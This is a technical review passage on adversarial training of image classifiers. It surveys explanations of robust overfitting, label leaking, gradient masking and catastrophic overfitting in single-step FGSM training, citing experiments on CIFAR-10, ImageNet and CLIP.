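Under this explanation, a stronger attack should improve robustness as long as it makes the network less certain. An attack does this at first, because it lowers the logit of the true class relative to the others. For a simple linear model, Zhang, Backes and Zhang prove that larger training perturbations, up to a certain size, produce adversarial examples the classifier is less certain about, and that one update on them makes it more robust. If an attack continues after the image has crossed the decision boundary, the logits in the example above could go from 2, 2 and 0 to 0, 4 and 0. The variance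 would return to 3.6, and the network would be as certain of the wrong class as it originally was of the right one.

### Features that classes share

A feature that two classes share can still help to classify an image. Wheels don't distinguish a car from a truck, but they rule out a frog. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) argue in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that networks learn such cross-class features early in adversarial training and drop them later. Wheels also raise the truck logit on a picture of a car, so once the training loss is low, dropping shared features becomes one of the few remaining ways to lower it further.

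To measure this, they split the logit of a class into the contributions of the individual features that enter the last layer. They average these contributions over attacked test images of that class, which gives a vector $A_i$ for each class $i$. Two classes whose vectors point in similar directions rely on the same features. The class attribution similarity adds up the positive cosine similarities over all pairs of different classes:

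$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\ne j}\max\!\left(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\,0\right)$$

With ten classes the maximum is 90. The next table shows how the measure changes during training on CIFAR-10 with different budgets.

| Training budget | CAS: epoch 10 | CAS: best | CAS: last | Robust accuracy: epoch 10 | Robust accuracy: best | Robust accuracy: last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
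| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At every budget, CAS peaks at the best epoch and then falls by half or more. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, Wei and colleagues found no significant change between the best epoch and the last. Above 8/255, robust accuracy again drops less. They attribute this to the lower CAS peaks, since a network that learned fewer shared features has fewer to forget.

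CAS alone can't explain robust accuracy, because at 8/255 the last epoch has a much lower CAS than epoch 10 but a higher robust accuracy. The link between shared features and robustness is also a correlation across epochs, and both could result from something else, such as memorisation of the hard images.

A small mathematical model partly explains why soft targets can help even when no label is wrong. Each of its three classes has one feature of its own and shares one with each other class. Above a certain perturbation budget, minimising the robust loss gives the shared features zero weight, although a positive weight would make correct classification under attack more likely. Label smoothing raises the budget at which this happens. In experiments, a network trained on soft targets from a teacher network also kept most of its shared features to the end of training.

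### Stopping the attack early

Adversarial examples can be too hard for a model to learn from, and starting with easier examples can help. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label. TRADES still fitted almost all the attacked training images, but PGD training failed to converge, and changing the number of attack steps or the perturbation budget didn't help. PGD training did converge when it began on clean images and gradually shifted weight to the attacked ones. Random labels are an extreme case, since PGD training converges on true labels without this change.

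Friendly adversarial training, proposed by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, applies a similar idea to each attack. Ordinary PGD always takes all its steps, but friendly training checks the network's answer after each step and stops a set number of steps, $\tau$, after the first mistake. With $\tau = 1$ and a maximum of 10 steps, the attack on an image that the network first misclassifies at step 3 stops at step 4, while an image that the network keeps classifying correctly gets all 10. Stopping early produces adversarial examples that the network gets wrong, but not by much. Zhang, Xu and colleagues start with a small $\tau$ and raise it during training.

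Friendly training mainly improves accuracy on clean images. With labels as targets, its reported accuracy is about 89% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 46% under PGD-20, compared with about 87% and 46% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. A Wide ResNet-34-10 that combines friendly training with TRADES has about 53.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.5% clean accuracy, compared with 53.1% and 84.9% for the original TRADES network. The attack steps that friendly training leaves out therefore seem to add little or no robustness, but there is no clear sign that they reduce it.

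Friendly training also has less effect as training proceeds, because more attacks run to full length as the network gets better at resisting them on its training images. By the late epochs, when robust overfitting sets in, the network classifies many adversarial training examples correctly, and for these the method is the same as ordinary PGD training.

A related method instead gave more weight to images that PGD breaks in fewer steps, which are mostly the hard ones. Liu, Huang and colleagues note that attacks designed against it later defeated it. By contrast, a method that learns a separate budget for each image reduces robust overfitting, and they found that it gives hard images smaller budgets.

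### Which explanations predict harm from extra steps

All four explanations predict that long training hurts. They differ on the budget and on attack steps.

| Explanation | Larger training budget | More attack steps, same budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised labels | Worse, because labels fit the altered images less well | Worse only if the attack gets closer to the worst point |
| Hard images | Worse | Worse only if the attack gets closer to the worst point |
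| High certainty | Better, within limits | Better until the network errs, possibly worse after that |
| Lost shared features | Worse up to 8/255, then less so | No separate prediction |

If robust overfitting comes from memorised labels or hard images, the number of attack steps matters mainly because it limits how far the attack can move an image. While the attack has too few steps to use the full perturbation budget, adding a step has much the same effect as raising the budget, so it should increase robust overfitting. Once the attack can use the full budget, neither explanation gives a reason to expect 40 steps to be noticeably worse than 10.

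Of the four, only certainty explains how extra steps could do harm within a fixed budget, by pushing an image well past the boundary until the network is confidently wrong about it. This explanation extends the theory, and Zhang, Backes and Zhang don't test the extension. The overfitted networks they studied have the opposite fault of being confidently right. Friendly training removes only these extra steps, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is close to that of TRADES, so if the steps do harm robustness, the effect is probably small.

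## Label leaking in single-step training

Training with only one attack step can fail badly, and a test with the same one-step attack may hide the failure. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported an early sign of this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Their network, trained on FGSM images, was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They called this label leaking because the perturbation seemed to reveal the true label to the network.

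### Higher accuracy with the attack than without it

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each batch contained 16 clean and 16 attacked images, and the budget varied at random from image to image, up to 16/255. One network trained on FGSM images. Another trained on a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label, the least-likely-class attack:

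$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y_{\mathrm{LL}})\big)$$

Here $y_{\mathrm{LL}}$ is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the clean image. The minus sign means the attack moves the image towards this class, whereas FGSM moves it away from the true class. Each network was tested against the same attack used to train it.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
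| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An FGSM perturbation of 8/255 raised the network's accuracy by 12 points. By one definition, an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but wrongly when the attack doesn't.

Leaking doesn't always push accuracy above the clean level. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014 and found up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused many more errors than that, so accuracy still fell.

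Label leaking adds information about the true class to the input. It is a different problem from label-like targets, which have lost information about the other classes.

### How a perturbation can reveal the label

Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that a one-step attack using the true label is a simple, predictable transformation, which the network can learn to recognise. A linear classifier with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, shows how simple it can be. If the score is $w\cdot x$, the gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of $y\,w$, and the FGSM perturbation is

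$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

Every image in one class gets the same pattern, and every image in the other class gets its negative. Anyone who knows $w$ can tell the label from the perturbation alone. The linear classifier can't exploit this, because the perturbation always lowers its score for the true class. A deep network can respond to the pattern nonlinearly. Its gradients vary from image to image, so the pattern is less uniform, but plain FGSM still produces only one perturbation for a given network, image and label.

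He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until robustness against multi-step attacks collapsed. They then gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label and counted how often the network predicted the random label. An effective attack would push this rate below the 10% expected from guessing. Instead, it was about 40% for a network trained at 8/255 and over 90% for one trained at 16/255. At 16/255, the network was mostly classifying the perturbation rather than the image.

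This ability can depend on a very small part of the network. When He and colleagues removed one of the 64 channels in the first layer, accuracy under FGSM with perturbations of 8/255 fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. But these networks are extreme cases, and a network with a milder leak may rely less on the perturbation.

### Why iterative attacks are harder to read

Kurakin and colleagues found no label leaking with iterative attacks, presumably because these attacks produce more varied and less predictable examples. Mądry and colleagues also attribute label leaking to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. By contrast, when they ran PGD repeatedly on the same image, the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another, so a network can't recognise them all by learning one pattern per class.

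Small steps also let the attack correct itself. If a perturbation makes the network more confident in the true class, the next gradient points away from that perturbation. But the steps have to be small. He and colleagues found that with steps of 12/255 or more and a budget of 16/255, taking more steps didn't prevent the collapse.

An iterative perturbation can still contain information about the label. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) examines defences for CLIP, a network that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. These defences leave the network unchanged and correct the features of each test image. They average the features of several noisy copies of the image, then move the original features towards that average or past it. CLIP's clean accuracy over 12 datasets was 66.5%, but with a strong correction, accuracy under PGD at 16/255 reached 85.3%.

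The attack used the true label to push each image away from its class, and the correction reversed that push, even for images that CLIP had misclassified before the attack. Without the attack, the same correction fixed almost none of those misclassified images, so the label information came from the attack. But the correction only has to undo a displacement, which is probably easier than learning to recognise many different PGD perturbations during training.

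### A leak without true labels in training

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the least-likely-class attack, which doesn't use the true label, and still found label leaking. The network's accuracy was 92.3% on clean images, 86.0% under FGSM at 2/255 and 95.2% under FGSM at 16/255. They argue that leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training, which changes the loss so that a step in the attack direction eventually lowers it.

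To see what this involves, let $s$ be the sign of the gradient at the clean image and follow the loss along the attack direction:

$$\phi(t) = L\big(f_\theta(x+ts),y\big), \qquad \phi'(0) = \|\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\|_1 \ge 0$$

Wherever the gradient isn't zero, the loss rises at first. If it is lower at $t=\varepsilon$ than at $t=0$, it must peak somewhere in between. FGSM uses only the slope at the start, so it steps past that peak.

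Na and colleagues looked for this bend in the loss by measuring the correlation between the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM image. In a 20-layer network, the average correlation was slightly negative for perturbations between about 1/255 and 3/255, so moving further in the same direction tended to lower the loss. The gradients at FGSM images and at least-likely-class images also stayed similar, so training on one attack could bend the loss for the other. The negative correlation is only suggestive evidence, because it is small, covers a narrow range of perturbations, and is averaged over 128 images.

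Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*. They found that some adversarial examples in single-step training have a lower loss than the clean images they came from, although the attack was meant to raise the loss.

The bend doesn't make the true label irrelevant, because the FGSM attack in Na and colleagues' test still used it. Under the least-likely-class attack at 16/255, the same network had 90.7% accuracy, below its clean accuracy. This is expected, because an attack that doesn't use the true label works only from the clean image and the network, so it can't add information about the label.

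The two accounts therefore describe the same behaviour. If the loss bends down for whatever label the attack uses, an FGSM step computed for "cat" ends up making the network more confident in "cat", just as it would if the network recognised the label in the perturbation. He and colleagues saw this when they attacked one image ten times, using a different class as the label each time. Small perturbations lowered the probability of the chosen class, but perturbations close to the full budget raised it. The accounts still disagree about training, where the results of Na and colleagues show that the attack doesn't need the true label to produce the bend.

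The ImageNet results also contain weak evidence of label leaking. In a separate comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, the network trained on the least-likely-class attack had 72.9% accuracy under FGSM at 2/255 and 76.2% at 8/255. A larger perturbation should not have made the attack weaker, though the network's accuracy under attack never exceeded its clean accuracy of 76.3%.

### Changing the target class or the starting point

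Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with attacks that don't use the true label, such as those that use the network's predicted label. This removes the misleading gain in accuracy but not the bend. If the network repeats whatever label the attack uses, an attack based on its own prediction leaves that prediction unchanged, so the network looks perfectly robust.

Adversarial training can also use the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, which *PixelDefend* (2017) describes as a way to prevent leaking. In Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, however, this gave almost no protection. Accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 was 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for a network without adversarial training and 85.3% for one trained on FGSM with true labels. The large gap between the two adversarially trained networks is odd, because their training attacks are identical for every image that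 the network already classifies correctly. Kurakin and colleagues don't explain it.

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, compared three one-step attacks for training: FGSM, the least-likely-class attack, and a similar attack aimed at the most confusing class, meaning the wrong class with the highest probability. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with each attack, with and without a random start, using a budget of 8/255. The test attacks in this comparison started from the clean image.

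| Attack in training | Random start in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under a 7-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least-likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least-likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

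Models trained on FGSM or the least-likely-class attack without a random start were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, but had zero accuracy against a seven-step attack. The least-likely-class result agrees with Na and colleagues that leaking can occur even when the training attack doesn't use true labels. Adding a random start removed the leak in both cases. It makes the perturbation less predictable and moves the point where the attack measures the gradient, so a bend in the loss surface close to the clean image is less useful.

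Training with an attack aimed at the most confusing class prevented label leaking even without a random start, but adding a random start raised accuracy against a seven-step attack by 9 points. When both used random starts, training with FGSM and training with the most-confusing-class attack gave about the same accuracy against seven steps. The 0.4-point difference is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

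The least-likely-class attack did worse, probably because it is a weak attack. It left the network trained on FGSM with random starts at 75.5% accuracy, while FGSM left it at 55.8%. It is hard to make a picture look like a very different class with a small perturbation. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) also reports that FGSM is the stronger attack, and uses it in training for that reason, despite the risk of label leaking.

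Even with these precautions, Wang and Zhang saw leaking again when they trained with budgets of 12/255 or 16/255. On ImageNet at 16/255, they had to replace the single step with two steps of 8/255.

### Gradient masking without a leak

The bend that makes leaking possible also makes the gradient a poor guide for an attacker, which is gradient masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, show why single-step training can lead to it. Training lowers the loss at the point $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ that the attack reaches, and a flexible enough network can do this in two ways. It can become robust, so that the loss is low everywhere within the budget. Or it can make the attack fail, so that

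$$L\big(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),y\big) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

The training loss is equally low in both cases, so it can't distinguish a robust network from one that only defeats the attack.

They tested the Inception network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the least-likely-class attack, which showed no label leaking. The attacks below all target the least likely class with a total budget of 16/256. The second attack uses half the budget for a random step, then takes the gradient step.

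| Test attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, single-step training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One gradient step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |

A small random step before the gradient step cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy by more than half. It lowered accuracy more than an extra gradient step did, so the gradient near the clean image was less useful to the attack than a random direction. The gradient there was larger than in the ordinary network, so a flat loss can't explain this.

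Attacks computed on this network were also weaker against other networks. The ordinary network kept 63.6% accuracy on them, compared with 56.2% when the attack came from another ordinary network. If the trained network had only learned to recognise harmful perturbations, those perturbations should have fooled other networks about as often as usual. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training had made the attack itself weaker.

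Masking can therefore occur without accuracy rising above its clean level, and leaking can occur without masking. In the CLIP tests, for example, PGD successfully followed the undefended network's gradients, and the correction then reversed the perturbation. In FGSM training, masking and leaking tend to appear together and develop over time. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that early in training on CIFAR-10, FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does, but becomes less able to do so as training continues.

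## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Single-step training often works for many epochs before gradient masking develops. The network then loses nearly all its accuracy under multi-step attacks within about one epoch, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting is slower and also affects networks trained with many-step attacks.

### One collapse, batch by batch

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on held-out images under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The network still resisted FGSM, so nothing looked wrong during training. Over three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 of 100.

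Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the single-step FGSM attack had been almost as strong as multi-step PGD, since the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM.

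To see what happens inside that epoch, Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, or every 25 in one run. Most of the fall happened within 75 batches. The table compares the last healthy checkpoint with the next one. The cosine compares the directions of the training attack and PGD-10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

| Measurement | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
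| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the two attack directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy rises during the collapse, so it gives no warning. Pan attributes the rise to FGSM no longer fooling the network, which then trains on effectively clean images. A weak multi-step test can also mislead. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the network was failing against PGD-10.

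The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Images also failed in a rough order, with about 16% of those that were robust at first failing at least 100 batches before the median one. These early failures had a smaller gap between the true class's logit and the next highest (median 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others).

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which moved 0.05% of the way towards the current weights at each update. The averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't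 reverse the drift.

The loss may be more sensitive to the drift than the 7.5% change suggests. Pan trained with strongly smoothed labels ($\alpha = 0.4$). If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a perfect fit gives a loss of about 1.44 and guessing gives 2.30. A 7.5% change in a loss of 1.9 is about 0.14, about a sixth of the gap between the two.

At least in plain FGSM training, the weights also evidently drift towards the collapse rather than randomly. Resetting them to their average worked for a different single-step method but not for plain FGSM. Pan attributes this failure to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually shifts the average too.

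### A one-dimensional example

A model with a single input value shows how one step can fail where several succeed. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by

$$L(\delta) = g\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$$

where $g$ is the slope at the clean input and $h$ is the curvature. Let $g = 1$ and let the budget be $\varepsilon = 1$. FGSM uses only the sign of $g$, so it always jumps to $\delta = 1$, where the gain in loss is $1 + h/2$.

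The slope at $\delta$ is $g + h\delta$. If $h$ is negative, the slope reaches zero at $\delta^* = -g/h$, and the gain there is $g^2/(2|h|)$.

| Curvature $h$ | Highest point within the budget | Gain at that point | Gain from the full step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | δ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −1.5 | δ = 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| −4 | δ = 0.25 | 0.125 | −1 |

With $h = -0.5$, the loss peaks at $\delta = 2$, outside the budget, so the full step is optimal. With $h = -4$, the full step overshoots the peak and ends where the loss is lower than at the clean input. FGSM overshoots the peak whenever $h$ is below −1, and it lowers the loss whenever $h$ is below −2.

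PGD gets close to the peak if its steps are small. With $h = -4$ and steps of 0.1, it moves to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The slope at 0.3 is −0.2, so the next step goes back to 0.2, and the attack then alternates between these two points, which both have a gain of 0.12. With steps of 0.75, the attack moves to 0.75, where the slope is −2, then returns to 0, and it keeps alternating between those points no matter how many steps it takes.

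The example understates the harm in a real collapse because it keeps the slope fixed. Changing $h$ from −0.5 to −4 makes the model more robust, since the largest possible gain falls from 0.75 to 0.125. In a real collapse, the slope grows as well. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found that the squared length of the input gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value, so the gradient became about six times as long. With $g = 6$ and $h = -14$, the full FGSM step still gives a gain of −1, but the largest possible gain, now at $\delta = 0.43$, rises from 0.125 to 1.29.

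Real networks show the same pattern along the FGSM direction. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network trained at 8/255 with FGSM perturbations of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. When they stepped the opposite way, which ought to lower the loss, accuracy was high at 2/255 but low at 6/255. A single quadratic can't produce that second drop, so the real loss has more bends than the example.

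Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nonlinear the loss is near a clean image by comparing the input gradient there with the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. The two gradients point in similar directions if the loss is locally linear. This similarity fell sharply when robustness collapsed. A network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters also collapsed, so depth isn't necessary, and one filter could be enough to make the network strongly nonlinear.

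Curvature explains why FGSM stops working, but not why the network becomes curved. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) also found, in experiments with a simple network, that high local linearity, meaning low curvature, might be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary.

### Training only on full-size perturbations

Kim and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting to the fixed size of the perturbation. FGSM always moves an image the full distance, so the network never trains on the points in between. They measure this effect as distortion. Among images that the network classifies correctly both without an attack and after the full FGSM step, distortion is the share that it misclassifies after some shorter step in the same direction. They tried 100 step lengths for each image.

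A 200-epoch training run on CIFAR-10 used FGSM with a random start. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD-7 collapsed. It disappeared between about epochs 45 and 72, and robustness returned. Distortion then came back, and the network never recovered. Networks trained with two-step PGD or seven-step TRADES showed no distortion at any time.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) also found that shorter perturbations did more harm than longer ones after the collapse. It compared FGSM perturbations at 20%, 60% and 100% of full length, and on a robust network the longer ones did more harm. The length of the training step also matters. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped the training images by the size of their input gradients. As the step size increased, networks trained on the images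 with the largest gradients collapsed first.

Distortion is almost a description of the collapse, so its timing is weak evidence about the cause. In a better test, Kim and colleagues kept the FGSM direction but trained on the shortest step they found that caused a mistake, and the collapse didn't happen. This suggests that leaving the shorter steps unchecked is part of the cause.

However, full-size perturbations alone are not enough to cause a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran a ten-step PGD attack and then increased every pixel's perturbation to the maximum allowed size, so the network trained only on full-size perturbations. Over five runs at 8/255, it averaged 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0.00% for FGSM training.

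The one-dimensional example can't show this difference because it has only two full-size perturbations, $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$. An image with thousands of pixel values has vastly more, and ten steps can find one where the loss is high. Kim and colleagues' account therefore holds only in a narrower form, in which the danger comes from taking a long step based on a single gradient.

### Perturbations that decay into noise

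Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, describe the collapse as a failure of the attack rather than of the network. Their FGSM-trained network's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 44.36% at epoch 20 to 0% at epoch 21. At each epoch, they used that network to make FGSM perturbations and applied them to a separate network trained with PGD-10. The perturbations grew more harmful at first, but at epoch 21 they suddenly became about as harmless as random noise.

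They call this perturbation underfitting and measure it by the gap between the strongest possible attack and the one that training uses:

$$G = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})$$

In the one-dimensional example with $g = 1$, the gap is 0 for $h = -0.5$ and 1.125 for $h = -4$. Training can widen the gap because, as Tramèr and colleagues pointed out, a weaker attack lowers the training loss just as real robustness does. Ordinary FGSM training has no mechanism for closing the gap.

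Li, Liu and colleagues tested this by updating the attack's starting point and step size to raise the loss while updating the model's weights to lower it. This removed most of the fall in robustness, which is good evidence that a weakening attack contributes to the fall.

The perturbations look like noise to a separate network and can be useless for attacking it, but they still carry a signal that the collapsed network can use, as the random-label test by He and colleagues showed. One of their collapsed networks classified nearly all FGSM images correctly but only 75.9% of clean ones. Calling the perturbations "noise" is therefore misleading, since mere noise should not have helped the network classify the images.

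Li, Liu and colleagues also apply their account to long training with multi-step attacks. The robust accuracy of a network trained with PGD-10 fell from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200, and during PGD-5 training the gap between accuracy under the five-step attack and under a 20-step attack kept growing. They conclude that the slow decline is mainly underfitting as well. If so, training with longer attacks should reduce robust overfitting.

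This part of their argument is weaker. An attack that is too weak should leave the network vulnerable on both training and test images. In robust overfitting, however, the network resists attacks on training images much better than attacks on test images. A weakening attack may add to the decline, but it doesn't account for that difference.

### A shortcut past the hard features

A network might also collapse because doing so lets it use features that are easy to learn but not robust. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested this by planting such features in the data. They added a faint pattern to every image, with a different pattern for each class:

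$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\,v(y)$$

The pattern $v(y)$ takes the values +1 and −1, and $\beta$ sets its strength. They then trained networks with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, which are small enough that training on ordinary CIFAR-10 doesn't collapse. The outcome depended on the pattern's strength relative to the budget.

| Strength of the pattern | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
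| Much weaker than the budget | About the same as on ordinary data | About the same as on ordinary data |
| Close to the budget | Changes from the level above to the one below | Falls to zero |
| Much stronger than the budget | 100% | High |

A weak pattern is of little use because an attack can overwrite it, while a strong one is enough to classify the images even under attack. A pattern of intermediate strength is enough to classify clean images but not attacked ones, so a robust network also has to learn from the original picture.

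In one run, the pattern had a strength of 8/255 and the budget was 6/255. Until about epoch 8, the FGSM-trained network used both the pattern and the picture. Then it collapsed, and its accuracy dropped on images without the patterns and on images that carried another class's pattern. It now relied on the pattern alone, as did a network trained without adversarial training. A network trained with PGD on the same data used both sources and stayed robust.

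The researchers changed one property of the data and produced a collapse that would not otherwise have occurred, which is unusually direct evidence of causation. They repeated the experiment on four other image datasets. The results show that easy features can trigger the collapse, but not that they trigger every collapse on ordinary images.

*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) gives indirect support by comparing networks' neural tangent kernels, which describe how an update on one image changes a network's output on another. The kernels of FGSM-trained networks resembled those of networks trained without adversarial training and differed sharply from those of PGD-trained networks.

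*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the shortcut is in the perturbation rather than the picture. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a trigger, such as a small pattern, in the training data, and the trained network assigns any image with that trigger to a chosen class. On this account, FGSM perturbations come to act as weak triggers for the true class, and the network then has one pathway for recognising triggers and another for recognising pictures.

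In experiments by Zhao and colleagues at a budget of 16/255, FGSM perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct at epoch 5, but their distributions overlapped completely at epoch 20, after the collapse. The overlap seems at odds with the idea of a trigger for each class. Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that the trigger pathway now dominates the gradients, and they suggest that the perturbations still contain a smaller class-specific part.

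To test this, they added a training term that rewards perturbations for differing from the running average of their class. The results for FGSM with a random start were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the extra term | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With the extra term | 73.34% | 44.15% | 33.99% | 21.00% | 14.76% |

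Discouraging shared class patterns prevented the complete collapse, as the backdoor account predicts. But accuracy was still 13 points lower under PGD-50 than under PGD-10, so some gradient masking may have remained. The comparison with backdoors is also imprecise, because a strong trigger would make the network assign nearly every image to the trigger's class, whereas the collapsed network was less accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

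### Why the collapse is so fast

None of these accounts fully explains why a network that has trained steadily for 20 epochs fails within 100 batches. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2026) attributes the speed to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. It determines how a small weight update $\Delta\theta$ changes the gradient that the attack follows:

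$$\nabla_x L(x;\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx \nabla_x L(x;\theta) + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta$$

An update changes the attack direction little when the matrix is small, but can change the gradient's direction substantially when the matrix is large. In that case, training against the earlier attack direction is little evidence of robustness to the new one.

Pan's measurements are consistent with growing instability of this kind. Over the 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of the cosine between the two attack directions rose by a factor of 150 to 280, and successive values became more strongly correlated. Both changes often occur in systems close to a sudden transition. However, Pan didn't measure the mixed Hessian, so the connection is only plausible.

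The 2026 work also proposes a training penalty based on KL divergence that limits the mixed Hessian. The penalty prevents the collapse in single-step training. It also improves robustness in multi-step training, which suggests that a milder form of the instability exists there too.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations describe different parts of one process. Full-size steps leave some perturbations untested during training, and weight updates can lower the training loss by weakening the attack. Once the attack is weak, the network can rely on easy features that a strong attack would make useless. A large mixed Hessian would make the change fast. These parts are consistent with each other, but no single experiment has followed the whole process.

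The experiment with full-size PGD perturbations shows that large perturbations alone don't cause the collapse. Consistent with this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that N-FGSM, another single-step method, avoids the collapse even with larger perturbations than FGSM's. This also counts against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps mainly by making perturbations smaller.

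The perturbation underfitting and weight drift explanations differ on what drives the weights. Li, Liu and colleagues hold that a weaker attack lowers the training loss, so ordinary updates move the weights towards weakening the attack. In Pan's account, the loss is nearly flat in that direction and gives no clear push either way. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded favours the first view, since training rewards correct answers on FGSM images. The persistent bias that Pan found in plain FGSM training also favours it. Pan's straight-line test can't settle the matter, because it starts from averaged weights, which may already have a lower loss than the network's weights just before the collapse.

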